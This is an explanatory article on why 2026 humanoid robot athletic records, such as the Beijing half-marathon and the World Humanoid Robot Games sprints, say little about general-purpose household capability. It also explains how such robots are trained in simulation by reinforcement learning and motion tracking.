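# Why athletic feats by legged robots do not show general-purpose physical capability

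## What have the record-breaking robots done, and what would general-purpose capability be?

A legged robot moves on legs instead of wheels or tracks. A humanoid has two legs, a torso and two arms, although companies also use the name for some machines with a human-looking upper half on a wheeled base. Engineers sort these robots' skills into two kinds. Locomotion means moving the robot's own body from place to place, as in walking, running or getting up after a fall. Manipulation means changing the position, shape or state of objects, usually with hands or grippers, as in picking up a cup, turning a key or folding a towel. Roboticists call doing both at once loco-manipulation. For example, a robot carrying a laundry basket upstairs has to keep its footing while the load shifts in its arms.

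A policy usually controls the robot's movements. In robotics, a policy is a learned program that turns sensor readings into a command for every motor, many times a second. The readings include the angle of each joint, the tilt of the body, and sometimes camera images. A robot is autonomous when it runs without human control or help during the task. In teleoperation, or remote control, a person controls it from a distance. The two can be combined, as when a person with a handset chooses direction and speed while a policy on the robot places the feet and keeps the balance.

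In 2026 humanoids beat the best human times at two running distances. In August the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, compared with Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. On 19 April another Chinese humanoid had run a half-marathon about seven minutes faster than any person ever has. The conditions of the half-marathon matter as much as the time.

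### The Beijing half-marathon

The race took place in Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city, over the standard 21.0975 kilometres. More than 100 teams entered, up from 20 the year before. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) describes a course with more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow sections. Some turns were close to 90 degrees, and the gradient reached eight percent uphill and six percent downhill, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). Human runners raced the same morning on a parallel track to avoid collisions with the robots. The robots started one at a time, 30 seconds apart, and a judge in a golf cart rode beside each one to record rule violations, battery swaps and penalty times.

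The organisers ranked autonomous and remotely controlled robots together, but multiplied the times of the remotely controlled ones by 1.2 to favour autonomy. A remotely controlled robot made by Honor, a Chinese smartphone company, ran the fastest time of the day, 48 minutes and 19 seconds, which the multiplier raised to about 57:59. First place therefore went to an autonomous Honor robot of the same model, which finished in 50:26. The Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that the runners-up were also autonomous Honor machines, at about 51 and 53 minutes. English-language reports call the model Lightning or Flash, two translations of its Chinese name, Shandian.

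| Runner | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning, remotely controlled (2026) | 48:19 | 26.2 km/h |
| Lightning, autonomous, official winner (2026) | 50:26 | 25.1 km/h |
| Human world record, Jacob Kiplimo, Lisbon (March 2026) | 57:20 | 22.1 km/h |
| Tiangong Ultra, winner of the first robot race (2025) | 2:40:42 | 7.9 km/h |

The robots improved greatly in one year. In 2025, operators guided most of them throughout the race, and only six teams finished. The 2026 winner was more than three times as fast as the 2025 winner, and nearly 40 percent of the entries ran without remote control.

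Lightning's designers built it for distance running. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), it stands about five and a half feet tall and its legs are about 95 centimetres long, more than half its height. Liquid circulates through the motors to cool them. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, regards the race mainly as a hardware demonstration. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), Ding explains that motors could already deliver enough power for short distances but overheated on long runs. The magazine compares the robot to a greyhound, and Ding also points to its proportions. The hip and knee motors are huge, the shins and feet are light so that each footstrike wastes less energy, and the arms are just big enough to help with balance.

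A week before the race, through the night of 11 to 12 April, more than 70 teams rehearsed the event in a full-scale simulation that covered route navigation, scheduling and emergency response, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). Qianxun, a satellite-positioning company, says in *From Remote Control to Full Autonomy* (2026) that for the race it supplied more than two-thirds of the autonomous teams with equipment that locates a robot to within centimetres. Support crews followed in vehicles. The rules let them intervene with an autonomous robot in four kinds of situation, and they stepped in when a battery ran low or overheated. The quickest crews swapped a battery in under ten seconds, and China Today singles out one team for needing only one swap.

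Within sight of the finish line, a Lightning robot veered into the roadside barrier, fell, and lay there until staff lifted it back onto its feet. Reports disagree about which Lightning it was. *Honor robot takes top honours in Beijing half marathon* (2026), a Reuters story carried by RTHK, says the winner fell, as does Yang's China Daily report, *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (2026). Gizmodo's *This Goofy Humanoid Robot Can Run a Half Marathon Faster Than You* says that the robot in the widely shared film was the remotely controlled one, and that the autonomous winner had no such trouble. The two robots looked almost identical and had the same name, so either side could have confused them, though more outlets name the winner. Both robots ran the distance faster than any human has, but the one that fell could not get up by itself.

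The organisers called a robot autonomous if nobody steered it. If autonomy means no human control or help during the task, a robot whose crew changes its battery or stands it up after a fall is not autonomous. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots to walk at Oregon State University, accepts that the unpiloted robots were autonomous "for that particular task", which he calls specialised autonomy. He compares them with early self-driving cars that could follow a lane and do nothing else. It would have interested him scientifically to see a robot set down in an unfamiliar place and told to get through a crowded market without hitting anyone, but no robot in Beijing attempted this.

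### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Roomba maker iRobot, called the race a "stupid publicity stunt". His criticism reflects an argument he has made for more than a decade, that people who see a machine perform one task well credit it with the competence of a person who could perform that task.

The mistake is tempting because the same inference works well with people. Brooks's 2017 essay in MIT Technology Review, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, gives the example of a visitor to a foreign city who asks a stranger for directions. The stranger answers confidently and the directions make sense, so the visitor also asks how to pay on the bus. The visitor hasn't tested whether the stranger knows about bus fares, but a person who knows the streets very probably does.

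Someone who finishes a half-marathon in an hour can surely also open a door, climb a flight of stairs and fold a shirt. Running did not teach them these skills, but the inference is safe because almost every adult healthy enough to run 21 kilometres learned to handle doors and clothes in childhood. Spectators rely on this fact without noticing it, and it does not hold for robots. Engineers can build a robot that runs but has never handled an object, or one that folds towels but has no legs.

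A feat is evidence of general ability only to the extent that generally able machines are more likely to achieve it than specialised ones. Specialised robots are probably more likely to set a half-marathon record, because a team that wanted a robot for housework would give it strong arms and good hands and accept a slower run. Ding describes Lightning's team making the opposite choice. A record time on its own is therefore weak evidence that the robot is a specialist.

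Brooks's older examples of performance without broader competence concern software rather than robots. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) used chess. A computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and programs on ordinary laptops later achieved higher rankings than any human has, but they could not explain why a type of move was good or teach it to a beginner. In the 2017 essay, he used image labelling. A program that could caption a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee, or roughly how far one flies.

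That last example is out of date, because current AI models that accept images answer such questions easily. Developers gave them this ability by training much larger models on an enormous range of text and images, not by improving captions. Brooks's 2017 argument did poorly if read as a forecast that machines would stay narrow, and the same could happen with robots. It is still a good rule about evidence, because a spectator who concluded in 2017 that the captioning program already understood Frisbees would have been wrong about that program.

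Jonathan Hurst helped build Cassie, a two-legged robot that ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021, and later co-founded Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouses. He compares faulting the Beijing robots for what they cannot do to objecting that the first cars couldn't fly. This is a fair defence of the engineers, and Brooks goes too far in dismissing the race as useless for any application. Du Xiaodi, an Honor engineer, told the Associated Press that the cooling system and structural reliability might carry over to industrial machines, which is plausible. But neither point shows that a robot that can run has general ability, and Hurst does not claim that it does. Agility has spent much of the past two years on the narrow problem of getting its robot to work safely in a warehouse.

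### What general-purpose capability would look like

General-purpose physical capability is the ability to do many different everyday tasks in unfamiliar places without new training for each. This excludes a robot that folds only one kind of towel, however well, a robot that can clear any table but only in its developer's laboratory, and a robot that needs a week of new demonstrations whenever the family buys a new kettle. The definition does not require legs. A wheeled robot with two good arms could get a long way towards general-purpose capability in a flat, though it could not climb stairs.

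General-purpose capability, as defined above, is a matter of degree, so a threshold is useful. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree Robotics, has offered one. Unitree is one of the largest makers of humanoids, and its robots performed a martial-arts routine on Chinese national television in February 2026. In Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), Wang says that the field will have its "ChatGPT moment" when a robot can enter an unfamiliar environment and complete about 80 percent of everyday tasks from simple voice or text instructions. Wang expects this in two to three years at the earliest and five to ten at the latest.

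Wang also says the bottleneck is generalisation, which means keeping up performance when the objects, places or instructions differ from those in training. This testimony carries extra weight because Unitree's publicity depends so heavily on athletic robots. In a controlled setting, with enough data, a robot's success rate (the share of attempts in which it completes the task) can come close to 100 percent, but it can drop sharply when the object or the room changes. A robot can therefore score almost perfectly in the room where it trained and still have very little general ability.

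The 80 percent threshold is incomplete as a test. It could mean that a robot does four chores out of five dependably and cannot do the fifth, or that it attempts every chore and botches each one time in five. A household could live with the first robot, but the second would keep breaking things. The threshold also doesn't specify how long a chore may take, or how much a person may help before the chore stops counting as the robot's own work.

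In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026), Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University proposes judging household robots by whether they can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether they can notice a mistake and recover from it without a person's help, and how long they work before someone has to step in. The last test is the easiest to overlook and perhaps the most practical, because a robot that needs help every ten minutes saves its owner no time, however well it works in between. Researchers call each instance of help an intervention, and counting interventions distinguishes a robot that can do a job on its own from one that needs close supervision.

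Wang's threshold and Fung's questions combine into a practical test. Testers would choose a house that the robot's developers have never seen and write a long list of ordinary chores in advance, without showing it to the developers. They would give the robot each instruction as they would to a human guest, with no retraining allowed. They would record which chores the robot completes, how often it succeeds when it repeats them, every intervention, and the time between interventions.

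The half-marathon tested very little of what that standard requires. The robots had one task, on a route their teams could rehearse, and handled no objects. The one widely seen mistake ended with people lifting the robot off the road. Interventions were part of the plan, and a vehicle followed each robot to make them possible. The result is still valid as a race, and the organisers were open about the rules.

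A feat of running or jumping can tell us something about general-purpose capability under certain conditions. A sprint would be informative if the policy that controls it also did part of the work in a kitchen, if the method that taught the robot to run could also teach it to fold laundry, or if the robots that run best were also the best at housework. These are all questions of fact, and the last is the simplest to check, because it only requires entering running robots and housework robots in the same competition.

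## What happened when sprinting and housework were tested at the same games?

The World Humanoid Robot Games came close to being that competition. Beijing held them for the second time in August 2026, and 666 teams from 16 countries entered 2,056 robots. The 51 events were 30 sports and 21 "scenario" events, in which robots did assigned tasks from homes, hotels, restaurants, shops, factories and libraries, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). One organiser wrote the rules for both kinds of event, and several companies competed in both.

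### Faster runners that could not stop

The athletic results improved greatly in a year. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) gives the best marks from both Games.

| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | – |
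| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | – |

If anything, the running times understate the progress, because teams could steer their robots by remote control in 2025, whereas the 2026 flat races admitted only autonomous ones. Han Gang, a motion-control expert at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which makes the sprint winner Tiangong Ultra, gives much of the credit to hardware. In People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), Han says the team's joints delivered 300 newton-metres of torque in 2025 and that the industry has since moved to stronger ones. Faster-discharging batteries, lighter materials and better control software also helped, but stronger leg joints do not improve a robot's hands.

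The sprinters were much worse at stopping. In the 100-metre final, several robots, including the winner, ran into a padded barrier that the organisers had put beyond the finish line. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) describes flying sparks, staff spraying fallen robots with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners leaving on stretchers. Randolph's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* also reports that a weightlifting robot crashed into the judges' table. The clock stops at the finish line, so bad brakes don't hurt a sprinter's time, but they would make the same robot unsuitable for a kitchen.

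The robots also lost most of their speed on obstacles. The Tianjiao team, which used the Beijing centre's robots and won the 100-metre final, took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds to win the 400-metre obstacle race (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*). That is more than six times the winning time on the flat. (The closing report by Zhang and colleagues gives the same time for the relay, probably by mistake.) The course had 16 obstacles, including boxes to climb, a net to crawl under, tyres and a row of raised posts (徐, 陈 and 吕, 2026, *从竞技到生活，机器人“运动员”如何当好“打工人”？*, China News Service). A person would also slow down on such a course, but the gap shows how much the sprint times depended on an empty, level track.

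Reports conflict on which sports allowed remote control. The city government, Xinhua and People's Daily say that every sport except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races required full autonomy. Gil (2026) checked the rulebook for *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* and found that running, football, table tennis and dance had to be autonomous, while teams in weightlifting, kickboxing and jumping could use remote control.

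The rulebook is the better authority, and it is consistent with a figure from Huawei, a technology partner of the Games. Huawei said more than 40 percent of events required full autonomy, according to Reuters' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026). If nearly all 30 sports had required it, the share would have been over half. By every account, then, robots set the sprint records autonomously, but they may not have set the jumping records that way.

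### Thirty minutes of housework

The household event was new in 2026. It opened on 18 August in a smart apartment in Beijing, with 38 teams. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, sets out the scoring:

- Tidying the living room earned up to 75 points.
- Folding clothes in the bedroom earned up to 100.
- Washing laundry in the bathroom and hanging it on the balcony earned up to 125.

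A robot had 30 minutes for all of this. Partway through, a voice announced that a parcel had arrived at the door. The robot had to leave its chore, bring the parcel inside and then return to the chore. Judges deducted points for colliding with things, dropping items and crossing boundaries.

The parcel was a useful addition. A robot that replays a fixed sequence of movements might get through the washing, but after the interruption it also has to keep track of which chore it was doing, how far it had got, and where in the flat to resume.

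Judges halved the score of a remote-controlled run, and a single human intervention made an autonomous run count as remote-controlled. A remote-controlled robot that did every chore perfectly would therefore get 150 points, while an autonomous robot could get 175 by doing only the tidying and the folding.

Most teams in the scenario events still chose remote control, according to *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*, a report by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网. One contestant told the site that the discount hurt, but that it was better than having the robot freeze or wreck the kitchen. If teams were trying to maximise their scores, they expected their robots to earn less than half as much alone as with a person in control. Some may instead have feared a repair bill. The article is very favourable to the winner, which looks better if its rivals needed human operators, so its claim about "most" teams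 deserves some caution.

Galbot, a Beijing company, won with a robot that operated autonomously. Its founder, Wang He, told Zhang and colleagues that the run took more than 20 minutes. Nearly all the other details come from the company's own account, reprinted in *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用* (2026) on 北青网, the website of Beijing Youth Daily. In that account, the robot picked clutter off the floor and put it in a storage bin. It also recognised a wallet and carried it through a narrow doorway to its proper place. It then folded clothes, including a pair of trousers, did the washing, hung it up and fetched the parcel.

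Galbot reports a score of 305 and calls it close to full marks, although the event was out of 300. The three chores alone add up to 300, which leaves no points for the parcel. Most likely, the parcel or an early finish earned extra points, making the maximum somewhat higher than 305. Neither Galbot nor Tao explains the difference.

The company also says 16 teams competed, while other reports say 38. The larger number is probably the whole field and the smaller one the teams that reached the last round, since Chinese state television describes preliminary rounds in the scenario events. Alternatively, Galbot may have mistakenly used the figure from the restaurant event, which had 16 teams.

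Two facts make Galbot's win more credible than a company video would be. First, the organisers made teams reproduce their skills on the spot after the event, to rule out cheating, and allowed up to five attempts. Galbot says it passed on the first with full marks. Second, the runner-up was also autonomous. 赵 (2026) reports in the Heilongjiang Daily article *世界人形机器人运动会上 “启元H1”家政赛道获佳绩* that this robot, from Harbin Engineering University and an industrial partner, completed every household task without remote control after more than three months of preparation. That account comes from the university, which has no reason to flatter Galbot. By August 2026, at least two teams had robots that could do a long sequence of chores by themselves, including handling cloth, in a flat set up for the contest.

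### Hotels, restaurants, shops and libraries

The hotel event took place at the Beijing Continental Grand, a working hotel. The Beijing News report *机器人挑战半小时内搬行李、理床铺* (2026) lists the steps. Within 30 minutes, the robot loaded two suitcases and two bags onto a trolley, pushed it to a given room, unloaded the luggage and returned the trolley. It then fetched a towel, two pairs of slippers and two bottles of water from a cleaning cart and put each in its place. Finally, it straightened the bed and put two dirty towels and a piece of rubbish into the right bins.

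Judges also marked neatness, so finishing on time did not guarantee a high score. Zhang Yizhuo, who competed on a joint team from Renmin University and the Beijing centre, found the building the hardest part. The corridors were narrow, and Zhang said a real hotel differed considerably from a constructed set.

The restaurant event used a mock food counter and imitation food. A robot picked up tongs, moved model buns from a warming cabinet to a plate, put the food in a microwave, turned the dial to five minutes and then filled a cup from a water dispenser. Xinhua reports that teams lost points if the dial was off by more than a minute or if the robot spilled too much of the drink. The winning team was the fastest to complete all three tasks in autonomous mode, according to the Beijing Daily report *“硅基帮手”迈出走向生活的第一步* (杨, 2026). Galbot's team won, and the company gives its time as 6 minutes 55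 seconds. The rules did not let teams fix the tongs to the robot's hand, so the robot had to hold them firmly enough to grip a bun without dropping either.

Galbot also won the retail event, which imitated a supermarket night shift, and says it took silver and bronze there too. 中国之声's *向上攀登、向下扎根！这届人形机器人运动会精彩纷呈* (2026), a national radio report, describes three jobs: collecting the goods on a delivery order, finding and refilling gaps on the shelves, and returning two misplaced items. Nobody reset the robot between jobs. Galbot says the order, the gaps and the misplaced items varied, and some shelves held lookalike products. If so, this was the Games' best test of generalisation, because a robot could not succeed by memorising positions. However, the type of job and the shop's layout were still known in advance.

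AgiBot, a Shanghai company, won the library event with a robot called G2. The robot worked on its own to collect and shelve returned books and put misplaced ones back in the right place. The engineers made a high-precision map of the library beforehand and marked the key points on it, according to *消防应急，图书馆整理…世界人形机器人运动会开赛，来看机器人如何拿金牌的* (2026), a report from the Nanjing news outlet 紫牛新闻. The robot used this map to plan its route and a publicly available vision model to read the labels on the spines.

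The same G2 won the fire-emergency event by remote control, copying the body movements of an operator in a virtual-reality headset. It had to identify a hazard, close a valve and use a fire extinguisher. The extinguisher weighed up to 5 kilograms, too much for most robot grippers, so the team fitted a bracket to the robot's wrist to hook it and a tilted bucket to the base to hold it. Assuming that judges applied the usual discount, which halves the scores of remote-controlled robots, no autonomous robot earned even half of the G2's score before the discount.

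Eight further events tested robot hands on precise tasks such as picking up beans with tweezers, weighing powder, prying off caps and connecting flexible cables. AgiBot's hand won seven of them, and LinkerBot's won the power-tool event by driving 18 screws in five minutes. People's Daily reports that LinkerBot's hand worked autonomously but does not say whether AgiBot's did. The contests show that robot hands have become capable hardware, but they provide less evidence about whether a robot could work out which screw to drive next in an unfamiliar cupboard.

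### Different machines for different jobs

The company that made the sprint winner entered a different robot, TianYi 2.0, to do the chores in the scenario events. TianYi 2.0 moves on wheels and adjusts its height between 130 and 165 centimetres, so it can reach both a towel rail and the floor of a bedside cabinet. Tao reports that the company entered four robots with a shared software platform in roughly 40 events, and that its stated aims were "higher and faster" on the track and "better at working" in the scenarios.

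| Event | Winner | Control | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | Tiangong Ultra | Autonomous | Two legs |
| Household | Galbot | Autonomous | Not stated |
| Restaurant | Galbot | Autonomous | Not stated |
| Retail | Galbot | Autonomous | Not stated |
| Library | AgiBot G2 | Autonomous, with a map made beforehand | Wheeled chassis |
| Fire emergency | AgiBot G2 | Remote control | Wheeled chassis |

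Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, writes that every robot at the Games needed two legs. That cannot have been true of the scenario events, where TianYi 2.0 competed on wheels. PassionateGeekz's *The 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games announces competition rules* reports that the 2025 rules already let robots in the scenario events use either wheels or legs.

None of the winners in the table won both a race and a work event. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because separate events favour specialists even if good generalists exist. A decathlete, for example, is an excellent all-round athlete but would still lose the 100 metres to a sprinter. The companies' choice of robots is stronger evidence. The Beijing centre had the fastest humanoid at the Games and could have entered it in the laundry event, but chose a robot that cannot run. AgiBot likewise came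 second in the 400-metre obstacle race but used a wheeled robot for the library event. Wheels are steadier and use less energy on a flat floor, and these jobs did not require the speed or spring that win races.

Galbot offers the best case for a link between athletic and domestic skill. At the opening ceremony, one of its humanoids played tennis against the former professional Zheng Jie, fell over, got up and continued. The company says that the same general capability, which it calls AstraBrain, lies behind the tennis, the housework, the restaurant and the shop, in "different bodies". If one trained model did all four, that would be much better evidence of general ability than any sprint. But the name AstraBrain could refer to one model or to a family of models trained separately for each job, and the company's account leaves unclear which. People's Daily reports that the tennis skill came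 from practising tennis for millions of rounds in virtual environments.

### Known chores, familiar rooms

The household event resembled the practical test of general-purpose capability in some ways. The robot had to respond to a spoken instruction in the middle of a job, and one intervention halved the score. But every team knew the list of chores in advance and could train for it. Chinese state television visited a training centre inside the skating oval where the organisers had built mock-ups of the contest rooms. 王, 高 and colleagues (2026), in *叠衣服做家务 人形机器人开启赛前冲刺训练 记者探营*, describe one team whose robot had cameras on its head and hands. The team collected images and movements for its model as the robot folded clothes again and again.

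Hu Rongqing, who led a team in the restaurant and emergency events, told Beijing Daily that the team used the same robot hardware for both and adjusted the software to suit each event's rules. Teams normally prepare for competitions this way, but a household could not adjust its robot's software whenever it bought a different washing machine. Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, said in the same report that the autonomous robots had done better in the preliminaries than many people expected, but that small changes in an object's material, softness or angle could still cause errors.

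The number of runs was also small. Galbot won the household event with one scored run and then passed one repeat check. Even if the check counts as a full second run, a robot that succeeds only 70 percent of the time would complete two in a row about half the time. The results come from a single flat. The event was not held in 2025, so the Games provide no comparison of how fast robots are improving at housework and at running. Galbot says its robots have worked for long periods in shops and pharmacies, which would be better evidence of reliability than a medal, though for a narrower kind of work.

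## How does a robot learn to sprint, jump or do a backflip?

Tiangong Ultra's developers trained three separate running policies in a physics simulator before the Games, according to Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work*. The team switched policies between rounds, and the robot's times fell from 9.39 seconds to 8.86 and then 8.64.

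Most athletic robots now learn in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Engineers then load the learned policy onto the real robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer.

### Practice in simulation

Engineers begin with a digital copy of the robot that includes the length and mass of every part, the range of every joint and the strength of every motor. A simulator calculates how this copy moves under gravity, the force of its motors and contact with the ground. One graphics processor can run thousands of copies at once. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikita Rudin and colleagues used 4,096 copies of a four-legged robot and took under four minutes to train a policy to walk on flat ground. With that many copies, one simulated hour gives about 170 days of practice.

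The policy starts as a neural network with random settings, so at first every simulated copy of the robot falls over. After each time step, the simulator calculates a reward. For a sprint, the reward might be the robot's forward speed minus small penalties for wasted energy and jerky commands. A copy that falls gets no more reward from that run and starts again.

The training algorithm, usually one called proximal policy optimisation, adds small random changes to the policy's commands. A second network, the critic, predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. The algorithm makes a command more likely if it leads to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. The critic never runs on the real robot, so during training it can use information that the robot's sensors could not supply.

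Over many rounds of this, the algorithm searches for the network settings that maximise

J(θ) = E_ξ ( E ( r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ) )

Here θ stands for the settings of the policy network, and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the policy acts 50 times a second and γ is 0.99, a reward one second away counts for about 60 percent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than one percent. The inner E averages over many runs, which differ because of the random changes. The symbol ξ is one set of physical conditions, such as a particular floor friction and motor delay, and E_ξ averages over all the sets the engineers include.

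The reward formula sets the score but not the technique, so the results can surprise its designers. Tiangong Omni, the smaller counterpart of Tiangong Ultra, won its 400-metre class in 45.66 seconds with its arms held up in front of its face. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) quotes Han Gang, the motion-control expert, as saying that his team had designed a human-style arm swing but the robot moved away from it during training. Fast arm swings heat the shoulder joints and use energy, and Han says the robot could not have kept them up for the whole 400 metres.

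### From a command to a torque

The policy's command is usually a target angle for each joint. A faster controller on each motor converts the target into a torque, or turning force:

torque = kp × (target angle − actual angle) − kd × joint velocity

The stiffness kp sets how much torque the motor applies for each radian (about 57 degrees) of error. The damping kd resists movement, which keeps the joint from overshooting. Suppose kp is 100, kd is 5, and a knee is 0.3 radians short of its target and already moving towards it at 2 radians per second. The motor then applies 100 × 0.3 − 5 × 2 = 20 newton-metres.

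*BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) keeps joint stiffness low, because a stiff joint amplifies sensor noise and gives little when a foot hits the floor. It sets stiffness to kp = I ω² and damping to kd = 2 I ζ ω, where I is the motor's inertia as it acts through the gears. The natural frequency ω, at which the joint would swing back and forth without damping, is a low 10 cycles a second. The damping ratio ζ is 2, high enough that the joint settles at the policy's target without swinging past it.

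A joint this soft seldom reaches the target angle, and it doesn't need to, because the policy learns to use the target to set torque. To push harder, it may set the knee's target well past the angle where the knee should end up.

Real motors also weaken as they speed up, because a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply. In the simulator used in *OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each joint can use its full torque up to a certain speed, above which the limit falls linearly to zero. Jia, a co-author, says in the talk *Building General Humanoid Robots in the Physical World*, "Real motors cannot produce arbitrary torque". Without the limit, a policy can learn a backflip that requires more torque than a real knee motor can produce.

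### Randomised physics

Even a carefully built simulator doesn't match the real robot exactly, and a policy trained in only one simulated world may depend on quirks that the real world lacks. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers give each simulated copy slightly different physics and train the policy to score well on average across all of them. This is why the objective above has an average over ξ.

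In the toughest stage of OmniXtreme's training, the floor's static friction coefficient varies from 0.3 (slippery) to 1.6 (very grippy). Commands take effect 5 to 10 milliseconds late, and the robot's centre of mass shifts by up to five centimetres. Every one to three seconds, a random push changes the robot's speed by up to half a metre per second in each horizontal direction. But the ground stays almost flat, with bumps and steps of no more than one centimetre.

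Wider randomisation ranges are not always better, because a policy trained to cope with too much variation becomes too cautious to complete a backflip. Liao and colleagues randomise only the floor friction, the joint calibration and the torso's centre of mass, and add random disturbances. They credit their results on real robots largely to accurate modelling and fast software. Wang and colleagues use moderate ranges while the policy learns the motions, then widen them.

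Engineers can also correct the simulator. Tairan He's thesis, *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills* (2026), includes a method called ASAP, which uses experiments on the real robot to learn how to correct the simulated one. Liao and colleagues object that such corrections tend to work only for the motion they were learned from.

Tiangong Ultra's team was still having trouble with transfer on the day of the final. That morning, the engineers tried a newly trained program that worked repeatedly in trials but then failed on the competition track. Baptista says differences between individual robots of the same model also caused problems for the team. So a policy can be sensitive to a change of track or robot even when the task is only to run in a straight line.

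### Copying a human motion

Speed is easy to reward, but it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip or dance. Motion tracking avoids this problem by rewarding the policy in simulation for matching a reference motion. Engineers record a person with motion capture, or take an animated character's movement, and adapt it to the robot's proportions. DeepMimic, a 2018 method for animated characters, popularized the approach, and most robot flips and dances now come from some version of it.

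In BeyondMimic, the simulator compares selected parts of the robot's body with the reference in four respects: position, rotation, velocity and rate of turning. For each of these it averages the squared errors over the body parts and converts the average into a score:

s = exp(−e / σ²)

Here e is the average squared error and σ is the size of error that the designers treat as normal, with a separate value for each respect. A perfect match scores 1. A typical error equal to σ scores 0.37, and an error twice that size scores about 0.02. The reward at each step is then

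r = s(position) + s(rotation) + s(velocity) + s(turning) − λ₁ L − λ₂ A − λ₃ C

L penalises joints that approach the limits of their range, A penalises abrupt changes in the commands, and C counts body parts that hit each other. The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set how much each penalty matters. The comparison allows the whole body to drift a little across the floor, so a push doesn't ruin the score for the rest of the motion.

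A run ends early if the torso, hands or feet stray too far from the reference. Each new run begins at a random moment in the motion, and Liao and colleagues make the moments where earlier runs often failed more likely to be picked. When the starting points were spread evenly, even 30,000 rounds of training were not enough for the policies to complete three sequences from long recordings, which contained cartwheels, spinning jumps and difficult balances. With extra practice on the hard parts, the policies completed all three after 8,000 to 10,000 rounds.

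### BeyondMimic and OmniXtreme

For *BeyondMimic*, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford trained policies to copy 25 of the 40 recordings in LAFAN1, a public collection of human movements. The recordings last several minutes each, and the training settings were the same for all of them. All 25 ran to the end in a second simulator, where a policy that had only learned the quirks of its training simulator would probably have failed.

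The team then moved 29 difficult clips to a Unitree G1, a humanoid a little over 1.3 metres tall. The robot did two cartwheels in a row, sprinted out and back, and jumped with a full 360-degree spin. It also performed Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration five times in succession, with a person restarting the controller each time. The hardware results don't include success rates, so they are good evidence that the robot can do these motions but weaker evidence of how often it succeeds.

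OmniXtreme comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Unitree, and Unitree's founder Wang Xingxing is a co-author. It addresses a weakness of earlier trackers. When engineers train one policy on many different motions, it tends to average them, and the most violent motions fail first. Wang and colleagues therefore split the training into three steps:

1. They trained a separate expert policy for each motion by reinforcement learning.
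2. They trained one large network to copy all the experts. The network controlled the robot in simulation, and in each situation that arose the expert for that motion supplied the correct command. The network produces its commands by flow matching, which means it starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps.
3. They froze the large network and trained a small one to add corrections to its commands, this time with realistic motor limits, wider randomisation and a penalty for very hard braking at the knees.

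In simulation, the finished policy completed 98.5 percent of runs on the full set of motions, compared with 83.0 percent for a single policy that learned everything by reinforcement learning from the start. On the real G1, the team made 157 attempts at 24 extreme motions, counting an attempt as a success if the robot finished the motion without human help and without an emergency cut-out.

| Type of motion | Motions | Attempts | Completed |
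|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 53 (96%) |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 31 (89%) |
| Acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| Breakdance | 5 | 22 | 19 (86%) |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 28 (93%) |
| All | 24 | 157 | 143 (91%) |

Without the third step of the training, flips were unreliable and acrobatics failed consistently. Realistic motor limits were enough to make the flips stable, but breakdancing also needed the wider randomisation. Acrobatic landings needed the braking penalty as well, because the sudden load on the motors could trip their protective cut-outs.

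OmniXtreme is more general than earlier policies. In simulation, it copied 89.5 percent of motions it had never practised, although a simpler policy trained from scratch already managed 85.3 percent. But someone still has to supply each motion, and the policy can't adapt it to the robot's surroundings. Its only inputs are the motion to copy and the robot's own joint angles, velocities and orientation. Without camera images, the robot would attempt the same flip if a table were in the way, and hit it.

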